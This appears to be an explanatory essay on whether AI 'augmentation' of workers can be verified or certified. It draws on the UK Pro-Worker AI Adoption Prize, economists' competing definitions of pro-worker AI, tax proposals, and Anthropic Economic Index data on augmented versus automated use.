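# Can augmentation be verified as a property of an AI system?

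## The claim that an AI system augments people, and what verifying it requires

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) and work, augmentation is the claim that a system makes people more capable or their work more valuable. It usually contrasts with automation, in which a machine takes over a task that a person used to do. Developers describe products as augmenting, employers use the word when introducing tools to staff, and at least one government now offers a prize for something close to it. The claim is hard to verify because it concerns people as much as software, and very different people can use the same software under very different managers.

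The British government opened its Pro-Worker AI Adoption Prize on 8 June 2026, for UK organisations that use AI in ways that benefit workers. Nominations closed on 7 October, according to the Cabinet Office's guidance, *Pro-Worker AI Adoption Prize* (2026). The economist and Nobel laureate Simon Johnson chairs the judging panel, which also includes Milena Mondini, chief executive of the insurer Admiral Group, and Mike Clancy, general secretary of the trade union Prospect. Johnson had already urged governments, funding agencies and universities to set up grants and competitions that would steer AI towards benefiting ordinary workers, in a Science|Business viewpoint, *We need to invest in ‘pro-worker’ artificial intelligence research, not automation* (2024).

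The guidance lists five kinds of use that could count: AI that increases productivity, gives workers new capabilities, creates new roles, creates products or services that raise demand for human expertise, or puts workers' voices at the centre of adoption. The organisers used the nomination form to ask how the AI served the organisation's business objectives, how it benefited workers, what the organisation had done to involve them, and how it could "evidence the pro-worker impacts". The guidance does not specify what evidence would be enough, how large a benefit has to be, or how long it has to last.

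Organisations could enter the prize, but AI products could not. The accountancy body ICAEW explained in *Prize to recognise worker-focused AI adoption to continue despite government changes* (2026) that the prize was open to businesses, charities and public bodies with at least five UK employees, provided they used AI and did not only develop it. Workers, unions, investors and the firms themselves could make nominations. The plan is to shortlist 50 organisations and then choose three winners, and business-school professors will write teaching cases about the winners. By early December 2026 the government had announced neither the shortlist nor the winners.

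### A support tool and its parts

A customer support tool illustrates what someone checking this claim would have to examine. A customer writes to a broadband company to dispute a bill. The tool reads the message, looks up the account and drafts a reply. A support worker reads the draft, corrects it if necessary and sends it.

Inside the tool is a model, a trained program that takes in text and produces text. The system is the model together with everything that fits it for this job: the link to the account database, the standing instructions, the window where the draft appears. The organisation that builds the system and puts it on the market is the provider. The broadband company, which puts it to use, is the deployer. (A company that builds a tool for its own staff has both roles.)

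The deployer's choices also change how the tool affects the working day. The deployer's configuration is everything it can set without retraining the model. That includes instructions, such as a limit on the refund a draft may offer, and permissions, such as whether the tool can issue the refund itself. It also includes approval steps, the interface, and staffing. Staffing matters because it affects how much time an agent has for each draft. With the same code, an agent can check a draft against the account in four minutes but usually can't in twenty seconds.

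### Claims, measurements and certificates

Suppose the provider advertises that its tool augments support staff. That is a claim, and so far nobody has tested anything.

Now suppose the broadband company runs a trial. Forty agents work for two weeks with the tool and two weeks without it, and on average they resolve nine complaints an hour with it and seven without. This measured difference shows uplift, which means that a person performs better with the system than alone. The result holds for those agents, those complaints, that month and that configuration. A bank with newer staff and harder complaints would learn something from the trial, but its own results might differ.

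A certificate is a third party's statement that a defined object met a defined requirement when tested. It is useful mainly to people who did not see the test. The bank could rely on a certificate instead of running its own trial before buying the tool, but only if the certificate gives it good reason to expect the same result in its own offices, which even a sound measurement may not do.

Nominators for the prize submit claims, with whatever measurements they can supply. Because the award is a ranking, three organisations will win whether the field is strong or weak, whereas all or none of the applicants might pass a certification test. The award also doesn't commit winners to anything afterwards, so a winner could reorganise its support desk the following spring and would still have won.

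### What verification needs

Verifying that an AI system augments people first requires a definition of augmentation. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. The economist Joshua Gans replied in a blog post that the paper left the meaning of "pro-worker AI" unclear, perhaps to everyone. He shares the broad aim of technology that raises welfare and spreads the gains more equally, but disputes the concept. His complaint is a little harsh, since the paper does offer a definition. However, that definition rests on the market value of expertise, so someone testing an AI system at a support desk, for example, would still not know what to record.

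Whether a tool counts as augmenting people can depend on which item on the prize's list it is judged by. Say the broadband company gets 1,000 messages a day and each agent can answer 50, so it needs 20 agents. With the tool, each agent can answer 80, so it needs only 13. Productivity has risen by 60%, but seven agents have no work unless the company finds them other tasks or the number of messages grows. The tool does well on productivity, the first item on the list. However, it has created no new roles, and these figures don't show whether the remaining 13 agents have gained any capability. The guidance says the five items "could" count, which is workable when a panel can weigh one nomination against another. A certifier would have to decide which items a system must satisfy, because a tool can meet one and fail another.

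Verification also requires a repeatable test with a pass mark. Repeatable means that a second tester who follows the same written procedure gets roughly the same answer. Because the test involves people, the procedure has to specify more than it would for a machine, including who the agents are, how long they have practised with the tool, which complaints they receive and what the comparison is. The comparison is easy to get wrong or to rig, because an agent with an AI draft will beat an agent with a blank screen more easily than an agent with a good library of stock replies.

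The tester has to set the pass mark before seeing the results, because otherwise almost any favourable number can count as a pass. The mark might be that agents with the tool resolve at least 10% more complaints correctly, with no increase in mistaken refunds. With only forty agents, chance alone can move the average, so a careful tester would check that even the low end of the margin of error reaches 10%.

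Verification also needs an object that stays the same after the test. A ladder that held 150 kilograms in the laboratory is the same ladder in the shop, but the support tool can change. The provider can replace the model overnight. The deployer can switch off the approval step so that drafts go straight to customers, which leaves no human agent to augment, even though the product keeps its name and most of its code. A certificate for the tool therefore has to prohibit changes, specify which changes invalidate it, or state that it applies only to the tool as it was on a past date.

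Finally, someone independent has to run the test, because the provider wants to sell the system and the deployer may want the award, a tax break, or a calm workforce. The tester still needs cooperation from both, since they control the logs and the agents' time. The prize only partly solves this problem, because its judges are independent of the nominees but rely on evidence from whoever made the nomination. Letting unions and workers nominate widens the range of people who can supply evidence, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking that evidence on site.

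The UK government wants more independent checking of AI in general. Its press release of 8 June 2026, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, announced a consortium with BCS, the chartered institute for IT, to write guidance for the AI assurance industry. It describes assurance as how people "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". Trustworthiness is a different property from augmentation. A support tool can be accurate, secure and well documented and still leave the agents who use it with duller jobs and lower pay. An assurance firm that wanted to certify augmentation would already have staff and methods, but someone would still have to tell it what to look for.

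### Three places to look

A tester who has chosen a property still has to decide what to test for it. The three candidates lead to quite different certificates.

If augmentation is a property of the system, a tester could examine the support tool with no support agents present. The tester could check, for example, whether the tool shows the account entry behind each sentence of a draft, or whether it can send anything without a person's approval. The product could then carry a certificate that any buyer could rely on, like the safety mark on a kettle.

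Or the property might belong to the person and the system together. The tester would then need to run a trial with agents, like the one at the broadband company, and the certificate would have to specify the version of the tool, the agents' experience and their task, for example agents with six months' experience handling billing complaints. A buyer whose staff fit that description could use the certificate, but a buyer with new recruits handling technical faults could not safely rely on it.

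The last candidate is the deployment, meaning the system in a particular workplace, with its staffing, targets and pay, and what the employer does with the time saved. The evidence would be rotas, wage records and interviews a year later. The certificate would cover one employer at one site for a limited period, so the provider could not honestly use it to advertise to anyone else.

The prize is about deployments, and its chair has co-written an argument for looking there. Acemoglu and colleagues write that pro-worker AI "is not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a vision for how to use technologies, including existing ones. Read strictly, this means that augmentation is not a property of the product, so inspecting the product could not find it. *Pro-worker AI, explained*, from MIT's Sloan business school, is less strict. It says that AI can make workers more capable, but only if leaders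 both design it and deploy it to augment human judgment. If design matters too, some of what a tester wants to know may be visible in the system, and a product certificate could cover that part. People who would certify products and people who think the exercise is misconceived disagree mainly about how much a certificate could cover.

### What could depend on the answer

The label could have financial consequences, because several governments and legislators are considering measures that would make money depend on it, or on something close to it.

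Public funding is the simplest case. The press release that launched the prize also announced more than £200 million to help British companies adopt AI, with no test of augmentation attached. The TUC (2025), the federation of 47 British unions, has called on the government for a "pro-worker AI innovation strategy", which would need some way to tell which projects qualify. In the United States, Acemoglu and colleagues propose using research grants, competitive prizes and government purchasing. Government insurance programmes paid 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, so their purchasing and reimbursement terms could shape which tools providers build. The economists concede that it is hard "in the abstract" to target work that complements people, and they suggest starting with health care and education, where they think the opportunities are already plentiful. A government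 could then favour a whole sector without certifying each tool in it, but a hospital choosing between two products would still have to work out which one helps its nurses.

Legal duties can also depend on whether a system is described as augmenting people, because some laws are less strict about systems that assist a human decision than about systems that make the decision.

Tax would put the most pressure on the distinction between augmenting workers and replacing them. *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) reports an effective US tax rate of 25.5% on labour, against 5% on software and equipment. A company choosing between another worker and another software licence therefore has a reason to prefer the licence before comparing how well they do the job. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes automation taxes on employers among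 its options, one of them a robot tax. A tax on replacing workers needs a rule for deciding when a purchase has replaced one.

A bill now in the US Congress shows what evidence such a rule might rely on. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a tax that AI companies would pay on their AI revenue or on the value of the tokens they sell (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), whichever is higher. They would owe it whether their customers use AI to augment or automate work. For open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the company that deploys the model would pay instead, if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Two broadband companies could run the same support tool on the same open-weight model, and the one that dismissed seven agents would owe tax, while the one that kept all twenty of its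 agents and answered more customers might owe nothing. The tax office would need payroll records to tell the two cases apart, and a certificate attached to the tool would not help.

Other proposals avoid the problem by choosing something easier to check. Two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, have proposed a credit for companies that retrain their workers in AI skills, worth 30% of the cost up to $2,500 per employee a year (Fortune, 2026). An auditor can verify the cost with invoices, though invoices won't show whether the training made anyone better at the job. Acemoglu and colleagues would tax hiring and training people at the same rate as equipment and software, so the tax office would not need to know whether the support tool augments anybody.

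## What augmentation can mean

"Augmentation" has at least four senses, so anyone testing whether an AI system augments people has to choose which improvement to look for. A worker may do a task better with the system, their labour may become worth more, they may gain or keep skill, or they may have more say over how the work is done. These improvements often occur together, which is probably why one word covers them all, but each can occur without the others.

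### Four senses of the word

Better task performance, which the broadband company's trial measured, is the easiest form of augmentation to observe. An electric cable stripper helps an electrician who used to strip wires by hand work faster, but the electrician may still end up poorer. Suppose the electrician can wire ten rooms a day without the tool, at £20 a room, and fifteen with it. If every competitor also buys the tool and the price drops to £12 a room, the electrician's daily takings fall from £200 to £180.

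A system is an economic complement to human work if it makes one more hour of that work more valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a food delivery platform in China that expects couriers who reach a locked building to phone the customer. Couriers with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and got worse reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024 the platform added a voice chatbot that converts between speech and text. The gap in reviews closed, and these couriers, who tend to have worked on the platform for longer, began to outperform the rest. The chatbot made their hours more valuable but did not teach them anything, and the old difficulty would return if the platform removed it.

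Growth or retention of skill concerns what people can do once they no longer have the system. The broadband company's support tool could, for example, hide its draft until the agent has written one, then show the two side by side. New agents would probably learn the billing rules faster this way, so the tool could pass a test of skill. But it could still fail a test of performance, because these agents would get through fewer complaints an hour than agents who simply correct the tool's drafts, and perhaps fewer than agents with no tool at all.

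Human control over the work means that people decide what to do, in what order, and whether to follow the system's advice. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) discusses a software support call centre where an AI tool suggests what agents should say and agents are free to ignore it. The newest and least productive agents improved substantially. The best agents kept full control of their work but gained little or nothing from the tool, and it may have been rational for them to ignore it.

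Control can also differ between technically similar tools. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant for cleaners, developed by a start-up with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. It turns work orders into prompts, plays instruction videos and uses a camera to check that the cleaner has finished the job. Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses its Flex delivery drivers through a phone app. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the technology differs little and attribute the difference in control to intention, since the Companion's designers wanted to support workers' autonomy while Amazon apparently wanted central control. The economists admit that they cannot predict whether employers will end up using the Companion as Amazon uses Flex. Intention is hard to certify because it isn't in the code and may change with the next manager.

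### The Turing Trap

The policy contrast between augmenting workers and automating their jobs draws heavily on *The Turing Trap* (2022), an essay by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could imitate a person so well that nobody could tell their answers apart. Brynjolfsson argues that researchers who aim at imitation end up building substitutes for workers, and that workers lose bargaining power when good substitutes exist.

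The argument depends on where the knowledge a firm needs is held. While it is in employees' heads, the firm has to keep them, pay them well and give them some voice in decisions. Once it is in software, the firm can own it and manage without them. The trap is that automation might still make society much richer, but people who have lost their bargaining power would be badly placed to demand a share.

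Brynjolfsson uses "augmentation" to mean enabling people to do things they never could before. This is mostly the economic sense, but it also involves control, because his concern is that people remain indispensable. He also thinks augmentation creates more wealth than automation. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, the Greeks would have had endless clay pots and plenty of leisure, but nothing close to modern health or living standards.

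Brynjolfsson thinks it unlikely that any government official could define in advance which technologies augment people, because most technologies both augment and automate, and much depends on how firms deploy them. He therefore favours broad incentives, such as taxing labour and capital more equally. He also calls for new benchmarks to replace the Turing test and steer developers towards systems that exceed anything humans could do alone. Such a benchmark could show that a system has new abilities, but not whether workers had kept their bargaining power, which was Brynjolfsson's reason for wanting augmentation.

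### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues replace the two-way contrast with five categories. For each category, they ask how it affects output per hour, the value of human expertise and labour's share, which is the part of the value produced that goes to workers rather than to owners of machines, software and other capital.

Expertise here means know-how for particular tasks. It earns high pay only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it. American school crossing guards earn around $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000, although both jobs consist of preventing collisions. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs years of classroom training and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

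| Category | Example | Output per hour | Value of expertise | Labour's share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Rises | Could rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Rises | Could rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Rises | Falls | Falls | No |
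| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter | Rises | Rises for entrants, may fall for incumbents | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Rises | Rises | Rises | Yes, unambiguously |

Labour-augmenting technology makes workers more effective at the tasks they already do. That is close to what most buyers would understand by an augmenting product, but the economists rate it only as ambiguous for workers. Higher output can push prices down, which is how the electrician lost £20 a day, and workers gain only if customers buy enough more. Tadepalli (2026), in *There’s no such thing as pro-worker AI*, gives the example of fertiliser, which raises harvests without taking over any farm task. People do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Output per hour rises in all five categories, so a trial that measures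 only productivity cannot show which category a tool is in.

The harm automation does to workers depends partly on which tasks it takes over. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them labour. They resisted AI, including with a long strike in 2023, because it threatens the storytelling skill that studios pay them for.

Expertise-levelling technology lets one group of workers do what used to require another group's training. Measuring a patient's blood oxygen level once required a phlebotomist to draw blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. A medical technician can now read the level quickly with a pulse oximeter. The technician gains, but the others may find their skills less scarce and therefore less valuable unless they can move on to harder cases.

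Only technology that creates new tasks clearly counts as augmentation. Ethernet and fibre optics created cabling work that no electrician had done before, so the know-how was necessary and scarce. People also took on more tasks relative to machines, which raised labour's share. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

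That clear yes follows partly from how the category is defined, because new work counts fully only if it needs valuable know-how. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and the economists regard these as closer to "more work" than to "new work", because people could learn them easily. Someone therefore has to see what the new jobs require before classifying the technology. The new work may also go to different people from those whose work was automated. After 1980, automation in the United States heavily affected production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial occupations, which often require far more education.

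### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their scheme with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, and their median pay was $79,000. They need vocational training and federal certification, though those without a certificate can work under someone who has one.

The Automator is a headset with cameras, microphones and thermal sensors. It directs the wearer through inspections and repairs so closely that, according to its developers, "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the job. The developers hope to eventually replace the wearer with a dexterous robot.

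The Assistant is for people who already know the trade. A technician uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes, and the Assistant asks questions, recommends tests and repairs, and fills in the regulatory paperwork. It also generates practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. In the story, technicians who use it diagnose faults better and become experts sooner.

Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Trainees practise in a virtual workshop and then get live support in the field, where experienced people are rare because the industry is growing fast.

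The Automator still needs a person to carry out every repair, so a rule requiring one would not exclude it. It might even score highest of the three on task performance, since it lets a recruit service an aircraft they could not have serviced before. But the wearer needs no mechanic's training and follows instructions all day, so an airline has no reason to pay them a mechanic's wage. The economists expect pay to fall even if airlines hire more technicians and robots never become good enough to replace them. A system can therefore need a person without augmenting them in the economic, skill or control sense.

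But they say the Automator would also benefit some workers. Pilots and cabin crew would spend less time grounded, which would make their expertise more valuable, and the mechanic's job would open to people who would otherwise earn less.

The Assistant is a mixed case. It extends what all technicians can do, including on rare and complex faults, but it also lets novices compete for work that senior colleagues used to keep for themselves. Liftoff is the only one of the three tools that the economists call unequivocally pro-worker, because by assumption almost nobody maintains spacecraft yet, so the trainees have no one to undercut. That could change in a few years, when the trainees will be the incumbents and newcomers trained faster by a Liftoff II will compete with them. The economists say this worries them less, since most people dislike competition and pro-worker AI cannot change that.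 Classifying Liftoff II would still mean considering the labour market as well as the software, because much the same program could move from new task-creating to expertise-levelling.

### Whether expertise can spread and stay valuable

Gans argues that the definition of pro-worker AI contains a paradox. To meet it, a technology must expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a technology that gives more people the capability makes it less scarce. Gans compares this with education, where the few people who could read and write did very well until universal schooling took away their advantage. Nobody concludes that schooling is bad for workers, yet it fits the description of an expertise-levelling technology, a category the economists rate as ambiguous.

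Acemoglu and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They say that technologies outside their definition are not necessarily undesirable for society. They also want looser occupational licensing, so that nurse practitioners with better tools could take on some of doctors' work. That would be an odd recommendation if they simply wanted to keep expertise scarce. The paradox is also weaker for new tasks, where capability and value can rise together until enough people have learned the skill.

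The comparison with schooling is weaker if AI takes over most skills, because people who lost the advantage of being literate could still specialise in something else. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, consider a future in which cheaper and more capable machines make human expertise economically worthless. The labour market would then no longer spread income across most adults, and they see preserving democratic stability as the central problem. Scarcity would then matter to nearly everyone who lives on wages, not just a privileged few.

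Gans also doubts that anyone can predict what a technology will do to jobs. The economists give the example of a classroom tool that works out where each pupil is struggling and suggests groups and lesson plans to the teacher. They say schools might then want to hire more teachers. Gans replies that the tool might instead let more people teach effectively, which would make it expertise-levelling. The history of bank tellers also shows how hard these effects are to predict. Tadepalli recounts that cash machines appeared to automate the teller's job but increased the demand for branches, and so helped teller employment. The iPhone, which nobody designed to imitate a bank teller, made mobile banking possible and cut the demand for branches and tellers.

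One of the real examples Acemoglu and colleagues give is a tool from Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, that helps electricians and engineers diagnose faults. Engineers reportedly finish maintenance reports in half the time with it. The economists expect the tool to raise demand for these workers, but acknowledge that they have no data to assess its effect on wages.

Gans would start by asking which costs the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution from fossil fuels. The paper attempts this when it argues, for example, that managers may automate to weaken employees' claim on profits, even where the new technology lowers overall productivity. Gans grants that the paper contains some discussion of such failures, but he finds it hard to connect them with the technologies it promotes. An official who followed Gans's advice would look for distorted incentives and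 could correct some of them without labelling any product.

### Which workers count

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejects both the definition and the goal. Its *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) argues that living standards rise largely because old tasks come to need less labour. If society needs fewer electricians to install the same cable, the others can produce something else. In the US figures it cites, about 66% of workers displaced from jobs they had held for at least three years had found work again. The share was 74.5% among those aged 25 to 54. Most displaced workers who had found full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. The article recommends retraining workers rather than steering technology.

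ITIF also claims that the economists' standard would have ruled out the tractor, which goes too far because the economists' paper describes automation as neither immoral nor intrinsically undesirable. The re-employment figures are evidence against treating displacement as the end of a working life, but they do not isolate the effect of technology, and roughly a third of the displaced workers were not in work. ITIF's argument about dull and painful jobs is stronger. A warehouse packer who moves to better work after a robot takes over the packing may be much better off, although the robot did not augment the packer in any of the four senses. Accepting this is consistent with saying that the robot automates packing. ITIF's real objection is to governments that would reward technologies for being labelled as augmentation.

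Agrawal and colleagues challenge the contrast between automation and augmentation, arguing that one person's automation can be another's augmentation. In their model, a product needs two tasks in equal amounts, so output is Y = min(y₁, y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the amounts of each task. Only skilled workers can do the first task well enough to be worth hiring. Splitting the job between two people wastes too much effort, so firms hire skilled workers to do both tasks, and everyone else earns a lower wage, w an hour, elsewhere. If an AI does the first task at a cost of c per unit, any worker can do the job with it, although splitting the tasks still loses a fraction β of the output. An hour of anyone's work is then worth (1 − β)(1 − c), and a firm can profit from the AI if this exceeds w.

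Suppose w is 0.3, β is 0.25 and c is 0.4, and everyone works two hours. Before the AI, a skilled worker makes one unit and earns between 0.6 and 1, depending on bargaining, while other workers earn 0.6 outside the industry. With the AI, an hour's work is worth 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, so both kinds of worker can earn up to 0.9. That is a tenth less for a skilled worker who earned 1, while the other workers' pay rises by up to half. Total pay rises because the model assumes that the others outnumber the skilled. The AI has automated a task and augmented most workers in the economic sense. This result assumes that workers capture the whole gain, and Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI would have enough market power to keep it.

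They also cite personal computers and the internet, which look like augmentation because they mostly did things that people could not do. Yet these technologies helped educated, well-paid workers most and widened inequality in the United States.

The two groups of economists disagree about ride-hailing. London taxi drivers typically study for three to four years to memorise the city's streets, and navigation apps now give that ability to anyone with a phone. Agrawal and colleagues emphasise the millions of people who could start driving for money. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55% in 2018, and they do not count ride-hailing as pro-worker. They acknowledge that the new drivers benefited and vastly outnumber the incumbents. The facts are hardly in dispute, so the pro-worker label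 depends on whose gains are counted. A certificate for a navigation app would have to specify which drivers it augments.

### Why scores for occupations cannot rate a product

Researchers have also tried to measure AI's effects on work across the whole economy. An exposure index usually breaks each occupation into tasks, scores how far AI could perform or assist with each task, and combines the scores. In a 2018 study of this kind, Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock examined 950 occupations and found that machine learning could do at least some of the tasks in most of them, but could not do every task in any occupation.

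In *How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other at Work* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of MIT's Sloan School of Management explain that exposure combines automation and augmentation, so a high score does not show whether AI will replace workers or help them. Their alternative, EPOCH, starts from abilities that they think AI does not easily replicate: empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope. They use it to score how likely AI is to complement people in tasks and occupations across the American workforce. Tasks that were new in 2024 scored higher than existing ones, and occupations with higher scores had grown since 2016. They describe the regressions behind these findings as non-causal, so the growth may have had other causes.

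EPOCH deals with the ambiguity in exposure, but it still scores the job, without using information about any particular product. An airline choosing between the Automator and the Assistant would find the same score for aircraft mechanics with either tool, although one would make the mechanics' training worthless and the other would build on it.

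## Whether augmentation can belong to the system itself

A provider can honestly sell a product as certified to augment people only if augmentation is a property of the product. There is a short argument that it isn't:

1. A certificate for a system is sound only if the certified property stays with the system in every use the certificate permits.
2. Whether a general-purpose model augments people depends on the user, the task, the settings and what the employer does with the time saved.
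3. So a certificate for the system alone cannot establish augmentation.

A general-purpose model is not trained for a single job. The same language model can draft a complaint reply, a poem or a tax summary, and the provider usually doesn't know which of these a customer will want. In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) argue for judging the workflow, meaning the steps through which people and software get a job done, and they treat the AI system as one part of it.

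### One model in two offices

Suppose two broadband companies buy the same support tool, running the same version of the same model. At the first company, a human agent compares each draft with the customer's account, removes a refund the company doesn't owe and adds a line about last week's phone call. The second company sends the drafts to customers unread. A tester with access only to the model could not tell the two companies apart, because the model produces the same drafts for both.

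The first office could show uplift, since agents who edit drafts may resolve more complaints than agents who write from scratch. The agents who edit also keep using what they know about billing, and they decide what the customer receives. Agents in the second office do no work on the replies, so there is none to measure. If they now spend the day on angry calls about wrong refunds, the tool has probably made their jobs worse.

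The second company may never have decided to automate anything. Its tool could have the same approval button as the first company's, but its agents could have only twenty seconds for each draft and press the button without reading. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe a milder version at the company that develops the Claude models. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce, so they have started building tools to monitor the output. Anthropic uses its own products unusually heavily, but any office could have the same problem once drafts arrive faster than people can read them.

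Even in the first office, the result depends on what the employer does next. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports few layoffs but reduced hiring, based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Staff at such a company might truthfully say that the tool helps them, but asking only staff would miss the people the company would otherwise have hired. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) cites evidence that early-career employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use generative AI in more automated ways. It attributes the decline more to how firms deploy the technology than to the technology itself. That is plausible, though these occupations may also differ in how easy their work is to automate.

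### What the usage data show

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, offers evidence on a much larger scale. A Claude model sorts each sampled conversation into one of five patterns, which Anthropic groups under automation or augmentation. The examples in the table come from the first paper in the series, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025).

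| Pattern | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user asks for a document in a different format | Automation |
| Feedback loop | The user asks for a fix to a program and pastes in each new error message | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks how neural networks work | Augmentation |
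| Validation | The user asks for a check of a database query they wrote | Augmentation |

On Claude.ai, the chat service, neither augmented nor automated conversations have been far ahead. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that 56% of conversations were augmented and 41% automated at the start of 2025. Automation led by 49% to 47% in August 2025, and augmentation led by 52% to 45% in November. Over the same period, directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% and then fell to 32%. The augmented share rose to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication.

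Such an even split would be odd if augmenting were a fixed trait of the model. The pattern also varies with the user. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task, although Anthropic (2026) warned in its March edition that early adopters may have been different from later users to begin with. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that people in countries with little Claude use delegated complete tasks more often, even after allowing for differences in what they used it for.

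The product matters too. Appel and colleagues found automated patterns in 77% of business use through the API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. In the newest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code, its programming product, with its general-purpose chat and Cowork products. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

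Anthropic also rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher, and about two-thirds of the gap came from people leaving more to Claude on the same tasks. These sessions more often run on Anthropic's most capable models, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet models. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the underlying model.

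This is good evidence for the sceptic's view of models, but weaker evidence for the same view of systems. The chat window and Claude Code are different systems built around the same models, and people seem to work differently in them. A tester might therefore find something worth certifying in the product even if there is nothing to find in the model. But the comparison doesn't show how much the product itself contributes, because people who already want to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason.

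The shares depend partly on which model sorts the conversations. When Appel and colleagues had an older Claude model sort the August 2025 conversations, the automated share was 45% instead of 49%. That difference is as large as the whole fall between August and November.

The grouping matters even more. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) uses the Index's data for 3,364 task-level interaction patterns and reports that 78.7% are augmentation, but it counts feedback loops, which are 32.5% of the total, as augmentation. Under Anthropic's grouping, augmentation would fall to 46.2% and automation would be in the majority. Researchers' disagreement is understandable, because someone who pastes in one error message after another is involved but may be contributing little that another program couldn't.

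*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives each occupational task a single label, based on which group contains more of the task's conversations. One task is labeled augmentation because 48.23% of its conversations fall in that group and 47.87% fall in the other. The label may be useful for a model of the whole economy, but a buyer could learn almost nothing from it about what will happen in their office.

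A certifier's most serious limit is that a chat log ends when the user leaves the chat. Handa and colleagues could not see whether people edited a response, checked it against other sources or used it word for word. An agent in each broadband office might type "draft a reply to this customer", copy the text and close the window. The Index would class both conversations as directive, even if one agent then spent four minutes correcting the draft and the other sent it at once. Handa and colleagues note that such editing may make the true share of augmentation higher than they measured.

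The groups also don't correspond to what happens to people's pay or skill. In the June edition, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Those with more automated sessions were more likely to say AI had raised the market value of their skills, and about equally likely to say they were learning more. The respondents were frequent users judging themselves, and Anthropic acknowledges that the data don't rule out an erosion of skill. Even so, the survey gives a certifier no grounds for treating a low automation share as a sign that users are doing well.

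### Properties that depend on conditions

A wine glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf, because it would break if someone dropped it. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. It belongs to the object but consists in what the object would do under certain conditions. If augmentation is a disposition, then it does depend on circumstances, as the sceptic says, but it can still belong to the system.

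Medicine relies on this reasoning. An insulin injection can save someone with diabetes and endanger someone whose blood sugar is already low. Regulators still approve insulin, but only for a stated condition and population, and the claim that it works covers only those patients. The certified property stays with the drug in every permitted use because the approval permits only the uses in which someone has shown it.

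An equivalent statement for the support tool might be that version 3.2 raises the share of billing complaints resolved correctly by at least 10%, compared with a good library of stock replies, when used by agents who have at least six months' experience, have at least four minutes for each draft and approve every reply. The office where drafts go out unread doesn't meet these conditions, so its results don't refute the statement.

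When a claim that a tool augments workers includes conditions, the conditions alone may account for the benefit. "This tool raises agents' pay wherever the employer gives them half the gain" is probably true, but it is equally true of a faster printer. A tester can check for this by changing the system and keeping the office the same, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. If the same agents, given the same time and the same complaints, do better with one tool than with another, the difference comes from the tool.

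Task performance could pass this check, and so could growth in skill, for example with the tool that hides its draft until the agent has written one. Pay is much less likely to pass, because two tools that save the same amount of time leave the employer with the same choice about how to use that time.

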